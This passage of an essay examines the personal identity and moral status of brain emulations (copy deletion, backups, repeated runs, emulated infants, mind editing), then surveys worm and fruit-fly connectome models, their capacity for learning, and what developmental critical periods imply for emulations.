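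Chalmers gives arguments both for and against the view that a person survives uploading. The argument against supposes that a scan leaves Dave unharmed. The man who walks out of the clinic has the obvious claim to Dave's house and friends, and the emulation looks like a copy. If the emulation is not Dave in that case, it is hard to see how killing the man would turn it into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists accept that it would, but they must then accept that one person's survival can depend on what happens to someone else.

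Suppose instead that engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave presumably survives each replacement, and after 100 months his brain is wholly artificial. If the engineers did the same work in hours, and then in seconds, it would begin to look like a destructive scan. If Dave fades out by degrees, the ordinary turnover of matter in people's brains might be slowly killing them too. Chalmers thinks the pessimist has a better reply, which is that a person's survival depends on the intermediate stages, as the Ship of Theseus's arguably does.

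He has no settled view. He leans towards thinking that destructive scanning preserves the person, though he would hesitate to undergo it, and he is reasonably confident that gradual replacement does. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this preference for gradual replacement and treat the two procedures as equivalent. Equivalence alone should not reassure anyone, because a person who is sure that scanning kills could conclude that gradual replacement also kills, but more slowly.

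Pauses raise fewer problems for identity, at least on psychological accounts. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare becoming an emulation to waking from a coma, and they think a move from one computer to another can also count as survival. A paused emulation resumes with all its memories and intentions intact, whereas a coma patient may lose some. Biological accounts are hard to apply because an emulation has no living brain. Their nearest equivalent would tie its survival to one machine or one unbroken process, so moving it between servers would kill it.

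A science of consciousness might reveal new facts that change the debate about personal identity. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) points out that before genetics, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father with everyone's acceptance. The discovery of DNA's role revealed a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people care about.

### Deleting one of two copies

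Suppose an emulation called Nora has forty years of memories. At noon her operators copy her, and the two copies, Nora A and Nora B, run at normal speed in separate virtual houses. In one version of the story the operators delete B at one o'clock, and in the other they delete her ten years later. In both versions, they keep no saved state of B from after noon.

At one o'clock, A and B differ in about 0.0003 per cent of the life each remembers. B may have read a few pages and made some tea. After ten years, each has lived for fifty years, and A knows nothing about a fifth of B's life. B may have married, changed her politics and fallen out with a sister whom A still phones every Sunday.

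If all that matters is the future B loses, the early deletion is worse. Suppose each copy would otherwise run for sixty years after noon. B loses nearly sixty years if she is deleted at one o'clock, and fifty if she is deleted ten years later. Most people would still feel that the late deletion is more like a killing, so something other than the lost future must explain the difference.

The continuity of a physical process cannot be the reason that B's running time matters. If survival depends on that continuity, A and B have been two individuals since noon, and deleting B is death whether she has run for an hour or for ten years.

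A psychological account is harder to apply. Nothing B thinks after noon affects A, so no psychological chain continues from B's last moment. Read strictly, the account implies that B dies even if she is deleted after an hour. But a sedated patient may chat with the surgeon and remember none of it the next day, and nobody thinks that patient died. If B's case is similar, she loses only an hour's memory when she is deleted at one o'clock. A strict theorist can reply that the patient's character continued through the operation, whereas A's character resembles B's only because they share a source. After ten years, the comparison with sedation fails. A doesn't remember B's marriage and hasn't become the person B became in it, so deleting B would kill her.

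On a closest-continuer account, the answer depends on whose survival is in question. The Nora who existed before noon survives, since A is the only remaining candidate. B survives as A only if A is close enough to her. A might be close enough after they have spent an hour apart, but would not be after ten years.

A follower of Parfit would not expect "Did B die?" to have a deep answer. On this view, B should ask how much of what she cares about in surviving will continue in A. If B is deleted at one o'clock, nearly all of it will, and she loses little more than an hour's memory. If she is deleted after ten years, A will still remember her childhood and early career, but the loss will be only slightly less complete than in an ordinary death.

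Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind could move to a computer only if it were an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a novel has many copies. On this view, deleting B after an hour would be like burning one copy of a novel, and nobody would die. After ten years, A and B would be more like different novels with the same opening chapters. Goldwater notes that this view conflicts with the leading theories of identity. It also fits badly with suffering, because B might be frightened, while burning a copy of a novel hurts nobody.

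The graded answer seems the most plausible account of why elapsed time matters. It explains why deleting a copy after an hour apart is close to forgetting, and after ten years is close to dying, without requiring an exact minute when one becomes the other. It does not make the early deletion harmless. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. If so, deleting B ends one of two streams of experience, whenever it happens. At five to one, B may also find little comfort in A's survival. How closely deletion resembles losing an hour therefore matters a great deal in any forecast where emulations routinely make short-lived working copies.

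The elapsed time that matters is the time the copies experience. At 100 times human speed, they would each have ten years of separate experience in just over five weeks.

### Backups and irreplaceable loss

Whether anyone could copy a person depends partly on physics. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the theorem prevents anyone from copying a brain. If a person's identity depends only on things like which neurons fire, the theorem is irrelevant, because ordinary information can be copied. If it depends on microscopic details that nobody can read without disturbing them, no one could ever make a backup of a human. Aaronson regards this as an open scientific question.

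Aaronson thinks the answer could make a moral difference between humans and emulations. He holds that irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives is wrong, and worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. By this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulation would be murder, but deleting one of several identical copies would be "at worst like property damage", because somebody could restore it. He likes that the rule doesn't require knowing whether emulations are conscious.

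The principle gives roughly Parfit's verdicts in Nora's case. The early deletion destroys only an hour of experience, which nobody will miss, while the late one destroys ten years of it that nobody can recover. But Aaronson's reason is that the rest of society loses something irreplaceable, whereas Parfit was asking what B herself loses.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson asks how a backup printout in a closet on the other side of the world could affect whether a deletion is murder, which is an awkward question for his own view. Part of the difficulty goes away if it matters whether somebody will use the backup. An emulation loses a day if her operators restore her tomorrow, but the printout does nothing for her if it stays in the closet forever.

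Even the repaired principle ignores the victim's own interests. Killing a man who has an exact twin is worse than property damage, however little knowledge the world loses, because he wanted to go on living. The principle also gives weak protection to a newborn, who has little knowledge to lose, and even weaker protection to an emulated infant whose operators saved its starting state and could run it again. This seems to me the decisive objection to using copyability as a measure of moral status. A backup can reduce a harm by making it reversible, but it doesn't lower the moral status of the being who is harmed.

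### Whether a second identical life adds anything

Nora's copies diverge within moments, but Kent considers copies that never diverge. In Kent's example, Alice is twenty-one and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan her brain. Her emulation will live out a good life in a virtual world that receives no input from outside. Any chance events follow a list drawn up in advance, so every run of her life will be identical. The operators can run Alice's life N times, or scan N dying people and run each life once. The first option is cheaper because it needs only one scan.

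If each life has value V, running Alice N times and running N different lives are both worth N × V, and the operators should choose the cheaper plan. Kent resists this conclusion. He uses *replication inferiority* for the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, and *replication futility* for the stronger view that they are worth no more than one run. He thinks it makes no difference whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

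Part of his case rests on intuition. He would be grateful for an extra year of life as an emulation, but hardly more grateful if he learned that somebody would replay the same year in isolation. It also seems unfair to him to give Alice N lives and the other patients none. And a universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people.

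A deeper argument for futility is that, if functionalism is right, there may be no fact about how many times an experience occurs. If every wire in Alice's computer were divided lengthwise, it would be hard to say whether the result was one computer running Alice or two. Perhaps all the runs of Alice amount to a single life.

Kent then shows that the idea must also apply to near-copies. If a perfect repeat adds nothing, a repeat in which one patch of colour briefly looks different can add hardly anything. He warns that somebody could use this to claim that the members of a disfavoured group are all alike and so worth less. He suggests that any sensible measure should treat every pair of existing humans as far too different for the principle to apply.

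Suffering is a harder problem for him. If an experimenter ran an hour of Alice's agony, rather than her good life, a thousand times from the same saved state, replication futility would imply that the last 999 runs made things no worse. Yet someone would be in agony in each run, and it would not hurt her less that others had felt exactly the same. Bostrom and Shulman's view that a second run doubles the experience is more believable here. It does not explain how to count the divided wires, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to repeat the experiment.

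The weaker view also has different implications when the lives are bad. Making the torments more varied would not be an improvement, and fairness would count against making Alice bear all of them. Kent's intuitions may therefore help us choose which good lives to create, but they do not show that a life counts for less once somebody is living it.

### Growing up, and the interest in staying alive

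An emulated infant would change far more on its way to adulthood than Nora does in ten years. The adult would remember nothing of its first months, and none of its opinions would date from then. Infant and adult would have almost no direct psychological links, but overlapping chains of small changes would still connect them, so on a psychological account they could be the same person. A human child at least keeps the same body as it grows, whereas an emulated infant may have only a virtual body, which its operators could swap.

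The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the direct links central. As *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains, he holds that a being has a *time-relative interest* in its future, whose strength depends on how closely its present self is related to its future self. Roughly:

strength of interest = future good × strength of psychological connection

Suppose a newborn and a twenty-year-old each have sixty good years ahead. If the newborn's psychological connection to those years averages 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adult's averages 0.7, multiplying years by connection gives interests in survival of 3 and 42. These scores are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the connection, but they illustrate why McMahan thinks death is worse for the adult even though both lose the same number of years. An early embryo has no psychology and so no such interest. *In Defense of the Time-Relative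 Interest Account* extends this reasoning to conclude that death would be no misfortune for a barely conscious being with no psychological links to its later self.

On this view, deleting an emulated infant would harm it only slightly, but deleting it later in its development would harm it more. Pausing it and never restarting it would amount to deletion. A temporary pause would be almost harmless, because the infant's links to its future do not weaken during the pause. But its carers would age in the meantime, and after a long enough pause it would wake among strangers.

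Restarting an infant from an earlier saved state is more troubling. A six-month-old that goes back one month loses a sixth of its life, but on McMahan's view this is a small harm, because the infant has few lasting memories or plans to lose. If the operators did this every month for eighteen years, they would reset the infant 216 times. It would never grow up, and it would never have a strong interest in continuing to live. One could add up the small harms, but each is small because the infant's present is only weakly linked to its future, and that weak link also makes it unclear whether the harms fall on one continuing victim in the way that matters.

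*Can infants have interests in continued life?* offers a way to resist this. People involved in an infant's life can anticipate its future on its behalf and judge that living on would be in its interests, even though the infant cannot. A carer could object to the resets on those grounds. But an emulated infant in an automated laboratory might have no carer, and it would be perverse if neglect weakened its claim. The reply works better if any informed person may anticipate the infant's future on its behalf.

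McMahan does not think that time-relative interests fully explain how bad a death is. Death can also be bad because of how it affects the meaning and value of the life before it, which matters in Nora's case but adds little in a newborn's.

An emulated infant's potential may help more with the worry that operators could shrink their obligations to it by freezing its neural connections. Bostrom and Shulman argue that potential depends partly on how close a being is to realising it, and on what would happen by default. A boulder would not have the potential to be a superintelligence just because some technology could turn it into one. A mind held back only by an arbitrary limit on its performance has much more potential. If operators could restore the infant's ability to learn by changing one setting, freezing its connections would leave most of its potential intact.

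McMahan counts every time-relative interest that an act affects, including interests that arise later, so damaging an infant differs from deleting it. Suppose a faulty learning rule leaves an emulated infant unable to form close attachments. The infant may hardly notice, but the adult it becomes will have a strong interest in being able to love people. If the operators delete the infant instead, that adult never exists and has no interests to frustrate. So a team that discovers such a fault might do less wrong by deleting the infant than by raising it with the damage. That conclusion is not absurd, but it gives the team a convenient reason to delete an infant when it could have repaired the fault.

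### Learning, treatment and replacement

Repairing a mind means editing it, and a large enough edit could produce a different person. Chalmers discusses a person whose whole mental architecture changes one component at a time. He thinks it reasonable to say that she survives if each stage has enough psychological continuity with the one before.

This may be right as a test of survival, but it permits large changes. A hundred small edits could turn Nora into someone with different memories, loyalties and tastes. Growing up changes a person at least as much, so the difference must lie in how the change happens and in what remains of the earlier mind to respond to it, rather than in the size of the change.

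When Nora learns Portuguese, her connections change through her own plasticity, and what she already knows and wants affects what she notices, what she practises and when she gives up. Her operators might instead write the finished skill into her connections overnight. She would not have learned it, but there would be no reason to think that somebody else had replaced her, because her memories and aims would be intact.

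An edit is treatment when it removes a fault or a source of distress and leaves the person with enough of their own aims and attachments to judge the result. Stopping a constant ringing in Nora's ears would qualify. Lifting a depression probably would too, even if it changed her mood more than the ringing ever had, because most depressed people want to recover. Deleting all memory of her dead brother to end her grief is harder to defend, because she might have preferred to grieve.

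An edit to Nora comes closer to replacing her when it changes the aims she would use to judge it. If the operators make her love a job she hated, she will thank them, but her thanks won't be evidence that they treated her well. What she wanted before the edit is a better guide, though consent to such changes raises other problems.

Pace matters for the same reason. If the operators make a hundred small edits over a hundred months rather than a hundred seconds, Nora has time to try each one and ask them to stop if she dislikes it. Chalmers doubts that speed affects, in principle, whether a person survives gradual replacement by parts that do the same job, but unlike edits, such parts leave the mind as it was.

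Restoring a saved state can look like treatment, for instance when it removes the memory of something terrible. The comparison with a sedative is fair if the operators take Nora back an hour, but if they take her back ten years to cure a trauma, she loses as much of herself as Nora B loses in the late deletion.

All of these tests work badly for an emulated infant. It has no settled aims to judge an edit against and few psychological links to its past that an edit could break, so on a psychological account of identity it is hard for an edit to turn the infant into somebody else. Yet an edit at that age could affect the rest of its life. The standard has to be the interests of the adult it may become. Repairing a failure to store new memories leaves the infant able to grow into many different people. Choosing a docile temperament to suit the operators rules out some of those futures, and the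 docile adult is unlikely to complain.

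## What running models of animal brains show about learning

An emulated infant could grow up only if experience changed its connections in the right way. Nobody can test that on a human brain, but researchers have built running models of the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly. Most of these models cannot learn anything that lasts. In 2026 a few people made fly models capable of lasting learning, though only in one small part of the brain.

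### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after piecing it together from several animals. Real worms learn from experience, becoming more attracted to smells that came with food and avoiding chemicals that came with harm.

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, models the worm's neurons, muscles and body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it can produce basic crawling, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the model gets no feedback from its movements. The project aims to add learning later. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, combines some sensing with realistic zigzag motion. Another team trained standard artificial neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms. These networks predict what the neurons will do next, but they don't model how a worm learns.

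A complete wiring map has not been enough to reproduce even the worm's tiny nervous system. Researchers activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can change how a circuit behaves for seconds or hours.

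### The fruit fly

In 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model of 127,400 neurons built from FlyWire's data.

Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model cell that adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires if the total gets high enough. Its voltage V follows this equation:

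τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + g

V_rest is the resting voltage, g is the input from other cells, and τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike (a brief electrical pulse) and V returns to rest. A moment later the spike changes g in each cell it reaches:

change in g = sign × number of synapses × W

The sign is +1 if the connection excites the receiving cell and −1 if it inhibits the cell. W is the effect of a single synapse. The change in g then fades.

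The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, W is 0.275 millivolts, and g fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds (Asis, 2026, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*). With these values, a resting cell fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at almost the same time.

Only the connections and the synapse counts come directly from the map. A machine-learning program predicts from microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases, which determines the sign of its connections. The resting voltage, threshold and time constants come from earlier research on flies and are the same for every neuron, although real neurons differ. The last value, W, is the model's one free parameter, and Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the team found it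 by trial and error.

The model still makes good predictions about feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers also compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on particular cell types. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. But most cell types have no such effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that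 do have the effect, with only one false positive.

Some of the fly model's failures have clear causes. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory cell on its own has no effect. In a real brain, it could quieten cells that were already active. Shiu and colleagues also found a cell type that matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. It probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

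### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and eats. Futurism quotes a co-founder calling it "a copy of a biological brain" that makes a body move. The brain is the model that Shiu, who now works at Eon, had published with colleagues. The company linked it to existing models of a fly's body and vision so that the body's sensors could drive the neurons, which could then move the body.

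The simulated fly's weak point is the link from its neurons to its legs. The FlyWire map includes no muscles, so Eon's engineers had to invent a way to turn firing rates into forces on the joints, and they partly trained it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that nearly all the freedom to adjust the fly's behaviour is in this link. By mid-October 2026 Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper about the link.

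The newspaper also describes an experiment in which Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body, with a small trained network between them. The fly walked convincingly, coordinating its six legs, even though a real fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. Realistic movement can therefore be misleading, because a trained link can produce fly-like walking from a worm's wiring. Another virtual fly, from the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind, doesn't use a brain map. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, its developers trained an artificial neural network on the movements of real flies, and the virtual fly walks and flies like a real one.

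On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Google and their partners published a better map, which covers the complete nervous system of a male fly. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that it contains 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain towards the legs and wings, so modellers have less to invent.

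Anyone could download it, and within days people had connected models of it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) reported one model of a fly brain playing *Doom*, a shooting game, and another repeatedly steering Mario into walls. Others danced, parked cars or traded bitcoin.

Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement through the fly's wiring. The maker of a simulated fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on one track and its skill did not transfer to others. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, or adjusted the connection strengths with the methods used to train AI. A simulated fly brain altered in these ways can acquire a skill, but the skill comes from the developer's training procedure rather than from anything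 a fly's brain does.

### Why fixed connections rule out lasting learning

In the model by Shiu and colleagues, only the neurons' voltages and inputs change from moment to moment, and both fade within a fraction of a second unless new activity renews them. Once a stimulus has ended and the network has gone quiet, the model is back in its starting state. If an experimenter paired a smell with punishment a thousand times, with a short rest after each pairing, the model would still respond to the smell as it had at first, apart from random noise.

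A network with fixed connections can still hold a short memory. Neurons in a loop can keep one another firing, as a ring of neurons in the fly's brain does to track which way the fly is facing. This memory is lost when the activity stops, so lasting learning requires a change that persists, such as a change in the strength of a synapse.

A simple plasticity rule can supply that change. Asis uses this one:

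change in w = −η × e × d × w₀

Here w is the strength of a connection from a cell that responds to a smell, and w₀ is its original strength. The cell fires at rate e, the dopamine neurons that signal punishment fire at rate d, and η sets the speed of learning. Because the rule multiplies e by d, the connection weakens only when the smell and the punishment occur together.

Suppose smells A and B each excite their own cell, and both cells connect to a neuron that makes the fly approach. A smell makes its cell fire at a rate of 10, and each connection starts with a strength of 1, so the approach neuron's response to either smell is 1 × 10 = 10. Let d be 1 during punishment and 0 otherwise, and let η be 0.02. Each time A comes with punishment, its connection weakens by 0.02 × 10 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The fly also smells B, but never with punishment.

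| Times A has come with punishment | Response to A, fixed connections | Response to A, with the rule | Response to B, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The four punishments have no lasting effect if the connections are fixed. When the learning rule changes the connection strengths, the fly loses most of its attraction to smell A, and the loss would persist if somebody switched the model off and restarted it with the new strengths. If a tenth of B's input came through A's cell, the response to B would also fall, to 9.2. Smells that share fewer cells are easier to learn about separately.

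### Fly models that learn

In a preprint from November 2026, Asis, an independent researcher, added this rule to a model of the whole female fly brain. He let only 18,674 connections change, all in the mushroom body, where flies form memories of smells. These connections run from Kenyon cells, which respond to smells, to output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell.

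He presented a smell by activating one type of smell receptor for 300 milliseconds. The model has no sensors for pain, so he delivered "punishment" by making 12 dopamine neurons fire at the same time. He presented another smell without punishment. Every trial started with the network at rest, so only the connection strengths could carry a memory from one trial to the next.

After 30 trials, the approach neurons' response to the punished smell had fallen from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. The balance between avoidance and approach neurons had shifted towards avoidance by 11.05 spikes a second for the punished smell and 1.43 for the unpunished one. With the rule switched off, the punished smell produced almost no shift. When Asis then punished the other smell, the trained brain learned 85.5 per cent as strongly as an untrained one and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

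A further test used a virtual fly body and a learning rule that also depends on timing, so that dopamine arriving before the smell strengthens a connection instead of weakening it. The fly learned to avoid a smell, unlearned this and relearned it, four times in a row. The public code does not yet include this test, so nobody else can check it.

These results show that a model with a fly's wiring can form separate memories and change them later. How much the wiring contributes is less clear, because Asis had to make several adjustments first. Originally, 44 of the neurons made the responses to all smells nearly identical, so he reversed the sign of their outgoing connections. Too few Kenyon cells then responded, so he made their inputs eight times stronger. When he made the inputs only six times stronger, the main learning effect was about half as large, and the model learned the second smell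 only about a quarter as well.

He also chose how fast the brain forgets. Each update moves every changed connection 1 per cent of the way back to its original strength, so after 30 trials without training the connections had kept 74 per cent of their change. That figure follows from the rate he chose, so it isn't a discovery about memory.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested a mushroom-body model with many different values for parameters that nobody has measured. The real wiring tended to outperform a comparison network at the values that let the model learn well. But recordings from real flies suggested other values, at which the model with real wiring learned poorly. Someone who adjusts a model until it learns could therefore conclude that the wiring explains the learning, when much of it comes from the adjustments.

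Asis lists four other public projects that add plasticity to models based on fly wiring, including one that covers the whole male nervous system. None had produced a written study. The *Doom* fly also has some plasticity. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, damage in the game activates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections. The developer, Alex Wormuth, says there is no evidence yet that the fly is learning to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning.

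This learning falls far short of the changes a brain goes through as an animal grows up. Thirty trials add up to nine seconds of smell paired with punishment. Asis's fly starts with an adult brain and changes the strength of existing connections, but it doesn't grow or lose any connections and has no critical periods.

### Were the virtual flies being mistreated?

A Reddit user suggested that the games tortured the fly, and someone else felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a virtual heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Mineault replied on 14 September that nobody had uploaded a fly, that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that no torment was taking place.

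His technical points support the first claim better than the second. He shows that many demonstrations barely use the fly's wiring and that the map leaves out much of what a simulation needs, so the models are poor copies of a fly. It doesn't follow that they feel nothing, unless feeling requires what is missing.

The newspaper Al Bayan, in *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل*, compares the connectome to a metro map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is on the train. Like Flux's version of the map argument, this is a stronger objection to a downloaded file than to a running model, in which signals travel along the lines. A functionalist still has to ask how much of a fly's organisation a model preserves, and whether real flies feel anything.

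If an animal avoids something after being punished, that is some evidence that it feels pain. In these models, avoidance is very weak evidence of pain, because the programmer wrote the rule that produces it. The two-smell example above also learns to avoid what was punished, and hardly anyone would think that a few multiplications can suffer. The dopamine neurons in Asis's model follow the same equation as its other neurons, and their spikes count as punishment only because his rule uses them to weaken connections.

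Behaviour that nobody had programmed or trained would be better evidence. For instance, a virtual fly might, because of its measured wiring, put up with mild punishment to reach sugar but give up when the punishment got worse. This test isn't yet possible in Asis's model, because at his settings sugar does not activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward. Even a success would not settle the philosophical disagreement, and a model's failure to behave like a fly wouldn't prove that it felt nothing.

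Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks the models are unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop, but the lack of respect makes him uneasy. The wiring came from a living animal, and he asks what people will do when the wiring comes from a cat or a human baby. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from models like these. That chance seems a better reason for concern than the possible suffering of today's virtual flies, and it is a reason to set rules for treating emulated animals before the models improve.

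### How close the fly model is to an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The model by Shiu and colleagues comes close to meeting their minimum for an emulation:

| Minimum requirement | The 2024 fly model |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the neurons | Met: about 91 per cent of the brain |
| An accurate connectome | Largely met, though it uses synapse counts in place of measured strengths |
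| A diversity of cell types | Not met: cells differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit |
| Neurons at least as detailed as simple spiking units | Met |
| Activity on the timescale of real firing | Met |

Meeting the minimum would not show that a model was accurate. The minimum also leaves out plasticity, which has its own scale, from a completely static network, through limited short-term changes and rules based on spike timing, to connections that grow and disappear. A second scale describes how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to days to years. An emulated infant would need to be at the top of both. Asis's fly is near the bottom of the second scale, and its plasticity consists of one rule for one type of connection.

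Most models also leave out neuromodulators. Asis includes dopamine, but as a single number that applies equally to all the connections it can weaken, whereas in a fly dopamine acts separately on different compartments of the mushroom body. Wiring maps leave out synapse strengths. Researchers could estimate these by recording a brain's activity and then mapping the same brain, but they have rarely done both in one animal. Even with both, many different sets of strengths often fit the recordings, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular cells and see what changes.

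A model of the fly's visual system shows that a brain model can work even when some of its values have not been measured. Researchers kept the measured wiring and adjusted the unknown values until the model could detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the model then matched findings about real neurons from around 25 independent studies that the researchers had not used to adjust it. The field has no agreed tests of this kind for whole-brain models.

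Testing development would be harder, because one map shows an animal at one moment. The worm is the exception, because researchers have mapped different individuals at five stages of development. Those maps show how the wiring differs with age, but not what each worm experienced or which rule changed its connections.

### What a mouse brain would take

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon next plans to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years, which would mean by early 2028.

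Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simple model neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of today's best graphics processors could do the calculations fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them. The connections between the processors could still slow the model down.

A complete map of the mouse brain is much further off. The largest piece that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Images of an entire mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, though new compression methods might cut that to around 8,000 terabytes.

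The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing all of a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion, while Eon raised $3.5 million in its seed round in December 2025. People spent 44 person-years checking the male fly map, and checking a mouse map at the same rate per neuron would take about 18,500. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, which would raise both the cost and the labour, while better software could reduce them a lot. Even so, a mouse emulation based on a complete map by 2028 looks very unlikely.

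A mouse depends on learning much more than a fly does, which Eon's co-founder underestimates in saying that modeling a mouse brain is now a question "of scale, not of kind". Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike from one individual to the next and that their wiring drives much of what they do, while learning plays a much larger part in the cortex of mammals. A fly model with fixed connections can still feed and groom, but a mouse or human model with the same limit would lose much more of what makes the brain work.

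## What human and animal development suggests an emulation would need

Evidence about what growing brains need comes only from animals and children, so it applies to an emulation only by analogy, and only as far as the model reproduces the relevant biology. A kitten raised in the dark has damaged sight because its visual connections depend on what it sees. Asis's fly model could spend a simulated year in the dark without changing, because he held every connection in its visual system constant.

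A more faithful emulation would therefore inherit more needs. Its makers could remove a need by leaving out the mechanism behind it, but that mechanism may also have another function that is essential to the mind.

### Patterned sight, early enough

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in young kittens. The closed lid let in some light but no shapes. Kittens that spent their first three months like this were blind in the closed eye. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) traces the blindness to the visual cortex, where most cells had come to respond only to the other eye. The retina showed no obvious damage, and the relay cells between eye and cortex still responded briskly.

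*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that when one eye was closed, over 98 per cent of the recorded cells did not respond to it. When the experimenters closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both, so the two eyes seem to compete for cells. In a normal monkey's cortex, the inputs from the two eyes fill alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. In a monkey that had lived for 18 months with one eye shut, the open eye's bands had spread over most of the space.

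Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, found that kittens are vulnerable to the effects of having one eye closed only during early life. The vulnerability begins suddenly, near the start of the fourth week, and ends around the end of the third month. Biologists call a period like this, when a brain needs certain experience to develop normally, a critical period. In monkeys it lasts up to two years, and they are most vulnerable in the first six weeks. In humans it may last five to ten years. Children born with cataracts can have poor sight for life even after surgery, whereas adults who have had cataracts for years see normally once a surgeon removes them.

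During the most sensitive weeks, even a short fault in visual input is enough to cause lasting damage. Wiesel describes a monkey whose eye was shut from the age of 8 days to 20 days, and its cortex looked much as it would have after months of closure. Another monkey had one eye closed for nine days and then used both for four years. It slowly regained some sight in the eye that had been closed, but most of its cortical cells still didn't respond to that eye. An emulated infant running at 100 times normal speed could lose the use of an eye in under three hours, the equivalent of twelve days.

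In monkeys, switching which eye was closed completely reversed the damage at three weeks of age but had no effect at one year. In experiments published in 1965, Wiesel and Hubel opened a kitten's closed eye at three months and shut the other for three more months. Of the 54 cells they recorded, 45 still responded only to the eye that had been open first. The harm also went beyond eyesight. One large cat in these experiments had led a group of about a dozen, but it became "meek and cowardly" and was still subdued and anxious 18 months later.

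Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, conclude that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that the critical period has no sudden start. Earlier researchers missed the early effect because they compared how strongly each eye drove the cortex. When they closed one eye in the first week after a mouse's or kitten's eyes opened, the closure also held back the cortical response to the open eye, so the balance between the two looked normal. They conclude that the only distinctive thing about the critical period is its end, when some of the changes become permanent.

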